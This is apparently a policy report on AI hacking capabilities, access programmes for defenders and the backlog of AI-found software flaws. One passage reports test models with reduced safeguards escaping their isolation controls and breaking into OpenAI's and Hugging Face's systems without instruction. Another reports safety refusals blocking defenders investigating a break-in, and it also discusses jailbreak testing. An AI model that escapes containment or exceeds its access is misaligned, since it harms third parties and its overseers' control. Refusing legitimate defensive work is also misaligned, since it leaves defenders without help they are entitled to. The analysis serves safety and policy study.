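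Older and cheaper models can find many software flaws. Anthropic said in May that companies had used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400, some in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. Neither count shows that these models would have found what Mythos Preview found. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

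An attacker who only needs to find some flaw in ordinary software may thus have had the means before April, in which case defenders had no lead against that kind of attack. They did have a lead of months against exploits for hardened software, but it had shrunk by October. Lambert describes how Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. He adds that a criminal would still have to put such a page where people would come across it.

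### How far open-weight models lag

AISI estimates how far an open model lags behind closed ones by finding the closed model with a matching score and comparing their release dates. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months before it. On the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI also matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6, using different tests. Barry estimates a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, which is at the upper end of AISI's range.

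The lag in general ability is similar. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI had estimated the previous October. These figures don't suggest that open models are about to catch up or that closed models are pulling far ahead.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimates open models, because it did not try to get the best performance out of them. It also warns that the lag does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If open models follow the best closed model by four to seven months, they should match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. But Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend, so if open models instead stay four to seven months behind that trend, they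 will not match it until between March and June 2027. The results for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 fit the earlier dates better, but are not conclusive.

The governments of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, also expected a short interval. On 22 June their leaders warned that AI models that would dramatically accelerate cyber threats were only months away, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). *'Act now'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that they called for a response from whole organisations and society at large. An operator could use this warning to plan for faster updates and more incidents, but it came 11 weeks after Mythos Preview's announcement and almost a week after GLM-5.2's release.

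### How falling costs spread a capability

Toner's case for an adaptation buffer depends on the falling cost of reaching any given level of AI ability. The argument goes back to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown. Chips deliver more computation per dollar each year, and better training methods need less computation for the same result. These improvements let more developers afford a given capability over time (the "access effect"), and let the richest developers build something stronger with their larger budgets (the "performance effect"). The richest developers therefore tend to discover a dangerous capability first, and everyone else reaches it later.

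A simple formula shows how long "later" might be. If a capability first costs C to train, a rival can spend B, and the cost halves every h months, the rival has to wait

t = h × log₂(C / B)

Suppose the cost C is $80 million, the rival's budget B is $10 million, and the halving time h is eight months. The cost has to halve three times to fall within the rival's budget, so the rival waits two years. A rival with $40 million waits eight months.

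Criminals do not have to train their own models, so their own budgets matter little. They can wait for the best-funded developer willing to publish its weights, and such developers are no longer small. CAISI puts Z.ai's market value at $65 billion in July 2026. The resources of these developers help to explain why the measured lag is a few months rather than a couple of years.

The cost of running a model also falls, so attackers can launch more attacks for the same money. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model released five months later, on tasks that both solved every time. It paid $12.50 per task for Claude and estimates the cost for DeepSeek at $0.28. AISI used list prices, which may not match the real cost of computing, but the 45-fold difference is large enough that DeepSeek would still be cheaper even if these figures were well off.

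Rivals can also catch up faster through distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to do this with Claude. A general release gives rivals answers to train on, so it can help them catch up sooner even if the safeguards stop every attacker.

### How developers buy more time

Safeguards let a developer release a model without giving everyone access to its hacking skills, but nobody knows in advance how long they will delay attackers. With Fable 5, separate AI systems watch for requests about cyberattacks, most biology and chemistry, and distillation, and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's cyber tests with these filters on, Fable 5 made no progress, though nobody was trying to evade the filters. Outsiders then spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that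 defeats the safeguards across many requests, and found none. AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic accepts that it probably cannot rule such methods out, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch people before they use them widely.

Safeguards also get in defenders' way. Axios reports that when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a break-in, leading American models refused to help because of their safeguards, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Anthropic tries to avoid this problem by giving vetted defenders Mythos 5, a version of its model with the cyber safeguards lifted.

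Delaying a release gives a developer time to build safeguards and gives partners time to make repairs. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos Preview. Eighteen days later it judged its own safeguards sufficient and released Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) contrasted the release with the company's position in April. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for only two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model. Partners had GPT-5.6 to themselves for about as long. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over GLM-5.3 once the weights were released.

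Anthropic went further on 30 November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would not release new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse had improved.

A company that delays a release cannot make its rivals wait. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the month that Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos Preview, and Axios observed in August that Chinese developers were pressing ahead as some American ones slowed down. In the formula at the start of this section, a delay changes only the delaying company's own date, so further delay gives defenders no more time once a rival's date is earlier.

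Anthropic largely accepts this. In May it predicted that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview, and gave that as the reason for letting defenders start early. The reply to the objection is that a delay by the leading developer still helps until a comparable model arrives, and that withholding the model also denies rivals the answers they would need for distillation. This is a good argument for a pause of some months by a company that is clearly ahead, but a poor one for a long pause, or for any pause by a company in second place, unless its rivals agree to do the same.

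Lambert has questioned whether the delay was necessary. A few weeks before his October essay, he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had come out in April, because GLM-5.3's weights had been out for more than a month with little visible harm. He largely stands by this claim, though a wave of critical flaws and reported hacks in October made him nervous about it. However, defenders had been repairing software with Mythos Preview for more than four months before GLM-5.3's weights came out, so the quiet September that followed cannot show what attackers would have done in April.

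## Company programmes that give defenders a model first

A developer that withholds a powerful model from the public must still decide who may use it and for what. Anthropic and OpenAI each named their first outside defenders in April 2026, and both have since built standing programmes with several levels of access. Anthropic's first partners used a model that was not available to the public, but most members of these programmes now get a version with fewer safeguards than the public one.

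### How open a release should be

A 2025 proposal for differential access describes three ways to release a model with hacking skills. A developer can promote access by offering the model widely, perhaps with open weights, and helping defenders adopt it. It can manage access by giving each group of users more or less of the model's ability. Or it can deny access by default, so that only a few defenders use the model, or in the extreme case only the developer and governments. Even then, the proposal calls for the developer to find some way of helping defenders, because a hostile state might build or steal an equivalent, and defenders who had never worked with such a model would be unprepared.

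The choice depends first on how capable the model is. The researchers borrow a scale from Britain's AI Security Institute that runs from 0, for no skill, to 6, for the skill of a well-resourced state. Level 3 corresponds to a professional with three to ten years' experience. A developer rates each hacking skill separately and uses the highest score, so a model that scores 2 in one skill and 5 in another counts as a 5. The developer should also allow for tools that customers may build around the model, which can make it much more capable at little cost. Safeguards can lower the usable level and allow a wider release.

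The researchers' other main consideration is how well an organisation could use and protect a powerful model, and how much harm an attack on that organisation would cause. The maker of an operating system ranks high on both counts, so in their example it gets the full model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security firms and researchers can use the model to write demonstration exploits but not to plan a whole attack. Everyone else gets the ordinary restricted version. The model's skills should also suit the organisation's work. A model that excels at finding unknown flaws is worth more to a software company than to a power company's incident response team.

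An attack on a small water utility could do great harm, but the utility may have nobody who can run the model or guard the account. The researchers suggest giving early access to companies that build security products for such operators. They also suggest that a government or other owner keep the most dangerous models to itself and use them to test other organisations' defences.

### Project Glasswing

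Anthropic's programme initially resembled another of the researchers' examples, in which a small group of major defenders works on software that everyone shares. Anthropic listed 12 launch partners: itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. The partners and the 40 or so other organisations could use Mythos Preview to search their own software and open-source code for flaws, test programs without seeing the source code, and simulate attacks on their own systems. They accessed the model through Anthropic's service or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so they could use it without holding its weights.

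Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, which partners could spend on finding flaws and writing patches. Beyond the credits, partners would pay $25 for each million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 for each million it generated. Open-source organisations also received $4 million in cash: $2.5 million for two security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation. In August Anthropic added a $35 million fund of credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

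On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says they came partly from industries the first group had barely covered, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. The common criterion was that a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

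The newcomers had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could start, and Fable 5 went on public sale on 9 June, only seven days after the invitation. From then on, the partners' main advantage was that Anthropic offered them Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cyber safeguards. Three days after the release, the US government's export control directive suspended all access to both models, so even trusted partners had no guarantee that they could keep working.

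### Anthropic's three tiers

On 6 October Anthropic moved the Glasswing partners into an enlarged Cyber Verification Program, which until then had offered a single level of reduced safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels:

- Defense Access covers incident response, the study of malicious software and the checking of reported flaws. Organisations and individuals can apply.
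- Red Team Access adds exploit development and authorised attempts to break into systems. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users.
- Specialized Access adds tests of systems such as power grids, aircraft software and transfers between banks, for up to 25 users per organisation. Existing Glasswing partners move to this tier.

Even with Defense Access, the safeguards block most of the model's ability to carry out attacks. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of 50 cyber tasks on Claude Opus 5.5, in which the safeguards blocked all 50 for an ordinary user and 46 for a user with Defense Access. With Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards.

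Higher tiers have stricter security conditions. Every member must confirm that it uses multi-factor login and replaces its access keys at least every seven days. The two upper tiers also require background checks, devices that the organisation controls and limits on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic retains members' data to look for misuse, but organisations with an existing exemption can opt out for internal work. No member may cause physical damage, destroy data on a large scale, launch denial-of-service attacks, commit extortion or interfere in elections.

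Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, though demand has slowed Red Team Access decisions. It sets no target for Specialized Access because it reviews each applicant with the US government. Customers who use Mythos through a cloud company wait about five more working days. The browser maker in the earlier example spent ten days on access. If it had needed Red Team Access through a cloud company, it would have spent about three weeks on access, even with Anthropic meeting its target, and would have finished on day 81 instead of day 70.

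### OpenAI's Daybreak

On 16 April OpenAI named the first organisations in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. The programme's premise, set out in OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), was that cyber capabilities should reach defenders broadly but that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". The programme is a form of managed access and started with a broader aim than Project Glasswing. In May OpenAI launched Daybreak, which combines access with security tools and support, and on 10 August it divided access into two tiers.

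The Daybreak Blue tier removes many of the refusals that defenders get from general models during tasks such as incident response and security assessments (The Hacker News, 2026). The Daybreak Red tier gives approved organisations specialised cyber models for work such as simulated attacks. By September, thousands of people at 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using the programme, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

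The most restricted model in the programme is GPT-6 Cyber, announced on 5 November. OpenAI offered it first to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers, who need extra approval. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* (Johnson, 2026) describes further identity checks, more frequent automatic checks when a user asks for something risky, and monitoring for rule-breaking by the model itself. *GPT-6-Cyber* (TrustList, 2026) lists the price as $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, a little below Anthropic's original price for Mythos Preview.

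OpenAI has tended to release its specialised models after the public ones. The government approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 on 8 July, and GPT-5.6-Cyber followed on 10 August. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported on 10 September that GPT-6 Astra was already going out to the public, with some cyber abilities restricted. GPT-6 Cyber followed eight weeks later. Defenders therefore depend on the public model's safeguards until their own version arrives. If criminals had found a reliable way round Astra's safeguards in September, they could have had much of its hacking ability before any defender had GPT-6 Cyber. They would still have lacked some of GPT-6 Cyber's ability, since it beat Astra on most cyber tasks in OpenAI's tests, even when Astra did not refuse.

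*Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a blueprint OpenAI published on 21 October, calls the present a "defender's window", meaning a limited opportunity to strengthen protections before advanced attacking capabilities become widely available. The idea is close to usable lead time, applied to defenders in general. The blueprint goes beyond access for selected partners by calling on governments to require developers, companies that host models, businesses that build on them and users to secure the systems they control. Rules for hosting companies could make open-weight models harder to misuse through commercial services, but they would not stop an attacker who runs such a model on private machines.

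### Google, Z.ai and a comparison

Google received Anthropic's model as a launch partner in Project Glasswing, and it now sells approved customers access to Anthropic's restricted models through its cloud. Amazon and Microsoft also do both. This distributes Anthropic's models more widely but doesn't give anyone early access to Google's own. The Chinese developer Z.ai came closer to running its own early access programme when it gave security partners a two-week preview of GLM-5.3.

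| Programme | Who qualifies | What they can do that the public cannot | Head start over public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, first partners | About 50 organisations chosen by Anthropic | Use Mythos Preview at all | 63 days before Fable 5, and some weeks more for those who began in March |
| Project Glasswing, June expansion | About 150 more, after security checks | Use Mythos Preview, then Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards | At most 7 days before Fable 5 |
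| Anthropic Defense Access | Vetted organisations and individuals | Do more defensive work without refusals | No fixed period |
| Anthropic Red Team and Specialized Access | Vetted organisations, with 75 or 25 users | Develop exploits and stage attacks with permission | No fixed period |
| Daybreak Blue | Vetted defenders | Use general models with fewer refusals | No fixed period |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red customers | Use a specialised model for finding and exploiting flaws | None over GPT-6 Astra, which came out about eight weeks earlier |
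| GLM-5.3 | Selected security partners | Test the model before its weights are public | Two weeks |

### Who gets left out

The criterion Anthropic used in June, that a successful attack on an organisation's code could be catastrophic, favours big software vendors over the organisations that use their products. A good argument for this is that one repair to a widely used operating system can protect every hospital that installs the update. But a vendor cannot find a forgotten password on a hospital's network, or repair a control system custom-built for one utility.

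Executive Order 14409 partly answers the objection by directing CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, but it gives them no right to a model, and CISA is short of staff. OpenAI has offered more concrete help. In September it committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, to be used within six months. In the United States, priority goes to water and electricity operators, local governments, community banks and similar groups. OpenAI is also running a pilot for public agencies and water systems with MS-ISAC, which shares threat warnings among state and local bodies. It had already offered up to $1 million in credits and technical help to states and utilities affected by attacks on American water systems.

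This is much more than the order provides, but Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. OpenAI's 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces equal at most about 1% of that number.

Many small operators will get help through an intermediary. Under Anthropic's rules, a security company can use Claude on a customer's behalf if its staff review the results and the customer never operates the model. The customer then needs no specialists of its own. However, TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* raises the concern that this shifts the risk to the intermediaries. A provider that serves 500 utilities is an attractive target because a single break-in might give an attacker access to all of them.

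Independent researchers had no clear place among Project Glasswing's partners, apart from open-source maintainers, who could apply through a separate scheme. They can now get Defense Access with a photo ID, but not the higher tiers. Anthropic has a reasonable case for the limit, because a person working alone cannot show the device controls and staff checks that it asks of a company. But some people who report flaws for a living also need to write exploits to prove them. The differential access proposal included letting a large number of well-meaning hackers do this under monitoring. A small testing company can still qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, has two certified testers and can show evidence of its work.

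Allied governments have better access than they did in April. Anthropic had extended access to more than 200 companies and governments by 9 June, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes access for NATO's communications agency. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. The US government still helps choose who gets Anthropic's least restricted tier, so an ally may have to satisfy both the US government and the company.

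The programmes' stated aims do not cover firms in China and Russia. Anthropic's launch announcement named both countries among the sources of state-sponsored attacks, and OpenAI's April plan discussed working abroad with democratic allies. Firms in the two countries are excluded because they might have to share what they learned with the state. The exclusion is also bad for people outside China who use Chinese routers, cameras and phones. Chinese vendors can still search that equipment for flaws with GLM-5.3, and they receive any fixes to shared open-source software along with everyone else.

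### Leaks, stolen accounts and accidents

Each new partner adds another organisation that might lose control of its access. If each one has a chance p of doing so in a given month, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n partners does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p were one in a thousand, an illustrative figure, the monthly risk would be about 5% with 50 partners, 18% with 200, and 86% with 2,000. The real risk could rise faster, because the first partners included some of the world's best-protected companies and later ones have fewer security staff.

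A stolen account is much less serious than stolen weights, because the thief can use the model only until the developer notices and closes the account, and the developer may have a record of what the thief asked. Anthropic has less to examine, however, if the account belongs to a member exempt from data retention. Limits on users, short-lived keys and background checks all reduce p. Even with the user limits, 5,000 people would have Specialized Access if about 200 Glasswing organisations each filled 25 places.

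The technology executive Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, concedes that vetting does not remove the danger, because intruders steal credentials and insiders can misuse a model whose safeguards are off. He still wants wider access because attackers use stolen accounts, leaked models or whatever else works, while defenders wait for authorisation, procurement and audits. His company sells AI software to military commands and, as he acknowledges, has a commercial interest in the access rules. But his main example is a real incident, the break-in at Hugging Face, where American models refused to help the investigators.

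In that case, OpenAI models being tested with reduced safeguards got round the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and reported three cases in which models had reached outside systems. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed. No partner leaked anything in these incidents, but they are directly relevant to partner programmes because a bank that runs a less restricted model on its own network could have the same kind of accident with fewer experts on hand.

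In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman treats the Hugging Face incident as a preview of what typical attackers will be able to do in the coming months. OpenAI also used a simulation of the incident to train GPT-6 Cyber, so that the model would learn which systems it may touch. Anthropic limits outgoing network traffic in its upper tiers. Because this safeguard is outside the model, it would help prevent the same accident even if training failed.

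### Commercial interests

The companies that choose which defenders get early access to a model also sell to those defenders. Security firms spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and Axios observes that selective access lets both developers make money from dangerous skills while restricting them. A security company with early access may find flaws and build products that a rival without it cannot match. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are among Anthropic's launch partners, also sell its models.

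That overlap is weak evidence of favouritism, because these three companies run much of the world's software and any sensible selection would have included them. The timing of the June expansion is similarly weak evidence of a commercial motive. RTTNews' *Anthropic boosts Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in 15 countries* (2026) notes that it came soon after Anthropic filed confidentially to go public, at a valuation close to $1 trillion. Expanding into hospitals and water systems would look good to investors, but it also filled the most obvious gap in the first group. Earning money from defenders also gives a company a reason to keep supporting them after the credits run out.

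A company's publicity about its own programme deserves suspicion because the company stands to gain from high numbers. Anthropic says its partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, based on a survey of only some of those partners. It extrapolates from this count and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

In late October OpenAI told some Daybreak Blue users that it would use data from their sessions to improve its models, even if they had chosen not to share it. Some users feared that they would be training a competitor. OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, told Johnson that users could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. A bank needs to know such terms before it joins, because it may be showing the model security flaws it hasn't yet fixed.

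Anthropic's published criteria improve on the government's secret framework, but the company can still narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. In April it suggested that an independent body, with members from industry and government, might eventually take over large projects of this kind. Such a body would have no products to sell to the applicants, though it would still depend on developers for the models.

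## From a discovered flaw to a finished fix

A trusted partner can collect hundreds of suspected flaws within weeks of receiving a model. People take far longer to check each one, judge its severity, and write and release a fix. Anthropic publishes counts of flaws at each of these steps for the open-source software it scans itself. The counts leave out what partners fix in their own products, but they are the most detailed public record of how quickly discovered flaws get fixed.

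### The path of one flaw

wolfSSL is an open-source cryptography library that runs on billions of devices. Mythos Preview discovered a critical flaw in how it checks certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's identity. An attacker could have used the flaw to run a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. Anthropic wrote on 22 May that the flaw had a patch, and its public identifier is CVE-2026-5194.

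A flaw like this starts as a candidate, Anthropic's term for any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that a model has produced but nobody has checked yet. Models now produce candidates much faster than people can check them.

Someone then has to reproduce the flaw independently. Anthropic has hired six outside security firms to do most of this work. A tester at one of the firms decides whether the flaw is real and rates its severity as low, medium, high or critical. The tester also checks for an existing fix before writing a report to the maintainers, the people who look after the project. Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step".

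People use severity ratings to decide which flaws to handle first, and Claude tends to set them too high. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and they confirmed that level for only 62%. In November, the firms gave exactly the same rating as Claude for 88% of 1,868 findings. Agreement is probably higher in the later sample because it contains only flaws on Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic reports the most severe flaws first, so the ledger may be missing many flaws that reviewers downgraded. Maintainers are stricter than the firms. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026), a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, looks at findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers have information about their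 software that a model may lack, such as whether an attacker can reach the faulty code.

In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data transfer tool curl, describes how its maintainers handle reported flaws. The security team had seven experienced maintainers. On average, someone replied to a new report within an hour, but several people then needed hours or days to assess it. If the flaw was real, the team agreed on its severity with the finder and wrote a first patch, partly to check that they had understood the problem.

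A finished patch may still wait for the project's next release. In October 2026 curl brought a release forward by a few weeks because of one high-severity flaw, only its third at that level since 2021. The same release fixed 21 less severe flaws, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026). Without the high-severity flaw, those patches would have reached users weeks later. Developers may also fix a flaw in a project's main code but not in a version that people use. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses these "backport gaps".

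The last step is the advisory, a public notice that tells users what was wrong and which version fixes it. Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to publish one. By 2 November, the flaws it found had received 230 CVE records and 503 advisories on GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. Together these outnumber the patches because a single flaw can have both a record and an advisory, and an identifier may exist before the patch does.

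### The figures for 2 November 2026

| Stage | Findings | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Everything the models flagged, before human review |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside firms checked |
| Judged valid | 6,009 | Real flaws, including duplicates and ones maintainers are unlikely to fix |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 after review and 3,225 sent directly without it |
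| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that maintainers answered |
| Patched | 629 | Flaws with a known fix, whether or not the maintainer replied |

The reviewers have reached only 17% of the candidates, and there is a second backlog of confirmed flaws waiting to be reported. The reviewers judged 6,009 findings valid, but Anthropic had sent only 1,862 reports by the reviewed route. Some of the other 4,147 were duplicates or flaws that nobody would fix. The rest include confirmed flaws that Anthropic says it has not had the capacity to report. In May, 827 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity were waiting for this reason.

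Anthropic's dashboard counts patches that maintainers have released, while its glossary requires only that a patch "has landed" after the report, which could include a fix still waiting for a release. Neither definition requires that users have installed the fix.

### About three patches a day

On 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of 97 patches. The changes over the next 164 days give two rates:

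Patches: (629 − 97) / 164 ≈ 3.2 a day

Reports: (5,087 − 1,596) / 164 ≈ 21 a day

At that pace, maintainers would finish about 97 patches during the 30 days of government access under the executive order, while receiving about 640 new reports. To keep up, they would have to work six or seven times as fast.

The figures support only a rough estimate. In November Anthropic found that many reported findings were duplicates of its own and stopped counting them, so its total for reports fell below October's. The May total probably still contains some duplicates, so reports probably grew by more than 21 a day. The true patch rate may also be higher, because some maintainers fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic then has to search for the fix with Claude and may miss it.

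In May, many reports were also still within the usual 90-day disclosure period, which Anthropic fairly gave as one reason for the low number of patches. But by late August, all 1,596 reports sent before 22 May were more than 90 days old. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them, or somewhat more if many were duplicates.

The overall rate makes protection look worse than it is, because maintainers fix serious flaws first. In May, 75 of the about 530 reports of high- or critical-severity flaws had patches (14%), compared with 22 of the remaining 1,066 or so (about 2%). A month's 97 patches would therefore probably fix a large share of the most dangerous flaws that maintainers knew about.

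### How a two-week repair fits a long queue

Anthropic also reported in May that a high- or critical-severity flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That average can include only flaws already patched, so it is consistent with a backlog of thousands. If a project receives ten reports on the same day, patches two of them in two weeks and has not started on the other eight, its average is still two weeks.

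The two-week figure also covers only severe flaws, which go to the front of the queue. For other flaws, most of the delay is time spent in the queue. On 2 November, 4,458 reported flaws had no known patch. Clearing them at 3.2 a day would take nearly four years, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

The browser maker in the earlier example allowed 30 days for repair, which is reasonable for one serious flaw at the front of the queue. A maintainer with 50 reports should add the waiting time to the repair step when calculating usable lead time. For the last few reports, the wait may be longer than all the other steps combined.

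### VulnCheck's criticism

The harshest assessment of these results is Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 9 November 2026). He counts only 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings, 15 of them since early September. He also counts 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of his figures, points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. The company therefore has a reason to want a strong headline, but its numbers come from Anthropic's own records.

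Anthropic's total of 629 covers every reported flaw for which it knows of a patch, while Garrity's 217 counts only the entries marked "fixed" in the ledger, a public list of the flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. KIberblick treats the 217 as a subset of the 629, and other ledger figures support this. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives 4,866 entries with the status "disclosed". Adding the 217 makes 5,083, almost exactly the 5,087 flaws Anthropic says it has reported. The other 412 patched flaws must therefore nearly all be among the "disclosed" entries.

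This is probably partly because Anthropic keeps a flaw's details secret for about 45 days after a patch, to give users time to install it. At three or four patches a day, that delay would explain roughly 150 of the 412. Slow record-keeping may explain others, since Garrity found in September that Anthropic updated the ledger rarely and in bulk.

Maintainers kept patching three or four flaws a day, about the same rate as over the summer. Garrity concludes from the 15 new "fixed" entries that fixes have stalled, but his September article gave Anthropic's patch total as 421, and maintainers had patched about 208 more flaws by November. The 217 is also hard to reconcile with VulnCheck's count of 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic. Comparing fixes with all 37,966 candidates is unfair to maintainers, because they cannot fix flaws that nobody has told them about. Even so, they had patched only 12% of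 the flaws they knew about.

Garrity's point about duplicates is better supported. They make up 4.4% of all candidates, but nearly 23% of the ledger's 7,349 entries. According to Poireault, Anthropic said in October that it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked for them. The November dashboard shows 3,225. The difference is close to the number of duplicates, which suggests that about a third of the unreviewed reports repeated something Anthropic had already found. Delay creates a different kind of duplicate, a report of a flaw that maintainers have already patched. Garrity found 18 of these among Anthropic's reports.

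He also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real, because it does not subtract duplicates. Anthropic discloses that the rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers will not fix. The rate is therefore a reasonable measure of whether the model invents flaws, but it poorly reflects how many reports are worth a maintainer's time. It also covers only the findings the outside firms reviewed.

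VulnCheck knows of only two CVEs, out of 442, that attackers have used, and Garrity takes this as a sign that the flaws were less dangerous than Anthropic implied. That may be so, but a successful programme would also lead to few attacks, because defenders found these flaws and patched many of them before publishing the details.

### Overloaded maintainers

Garrity's other example is curl, which he says decided that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic were not vulnerabilities. That count covered only part of a batch of 45 reports, which arrived in one email on 5 November. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the team's initial verdict on the whole batch. The team confirmed five vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 reports described ordinary bugs with no real security consequences, and three described things that weren't bugs at all. Following the advice in the last report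 would have created the vulnerability it described.

This was only partly a failure. Anthropic had rated 44 of the findings low and one medium, so it had not claimed to have found anything dramatic. Of the 45, 41 pointed to a real problem. The curl team had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg thinks the reports were high quality but labelled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. He may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

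In 2025 curl received three or four security reports a week, so the email contained about three months' worth. By mid-November 2026 the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, from all sources, according to *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*. The project cannot ignore the minor ones, because if it refuses a CVE for a genuine vulnerability, the finder can appeal and someone else will issue it.

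On 26 October curl began asking people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, giving up the secrecy that coordinated disclosure depends on for those flaws. Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that the main maintainers were overloaded and needed others to help assess reports and check fixes. He concedes that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws, which is why the team still handles serious ones in private. The project's policy also asks finders to explain a flaw briefly in their own words instead of pasting in long AI-generated text.

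Several maintainers of other projects told Anthropic in the spring that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Aspen Digital, a policy programme, concluded over the summer that the constraints were now maintainers' time, users' ability to keep up with patches, and the work of checking flaws rather than finding them.

### Reports without human review

Anthropic opened OSS Scanner, a free service, on 8 October in response to its own backlog of unreviewed findings. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months and reviewed only about 6,000. Projects that join receive the model's reports directly, with steps to reproduce each flaw and sometimes a suggested patch. Their maintainers can tell Anthropic which parts to test and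 how to rate severity.

Skipping the review removes a delay that can last months, but maintainers then have to check the findings themselves. Anthropic recognises this and, according to its *OSS Scanner* page, intends the service for projects that already keep up with verified reports of severe flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, adds that unreviewed findings carry no compulsory 90-day deadline, and that projects can pause the reports or leave.

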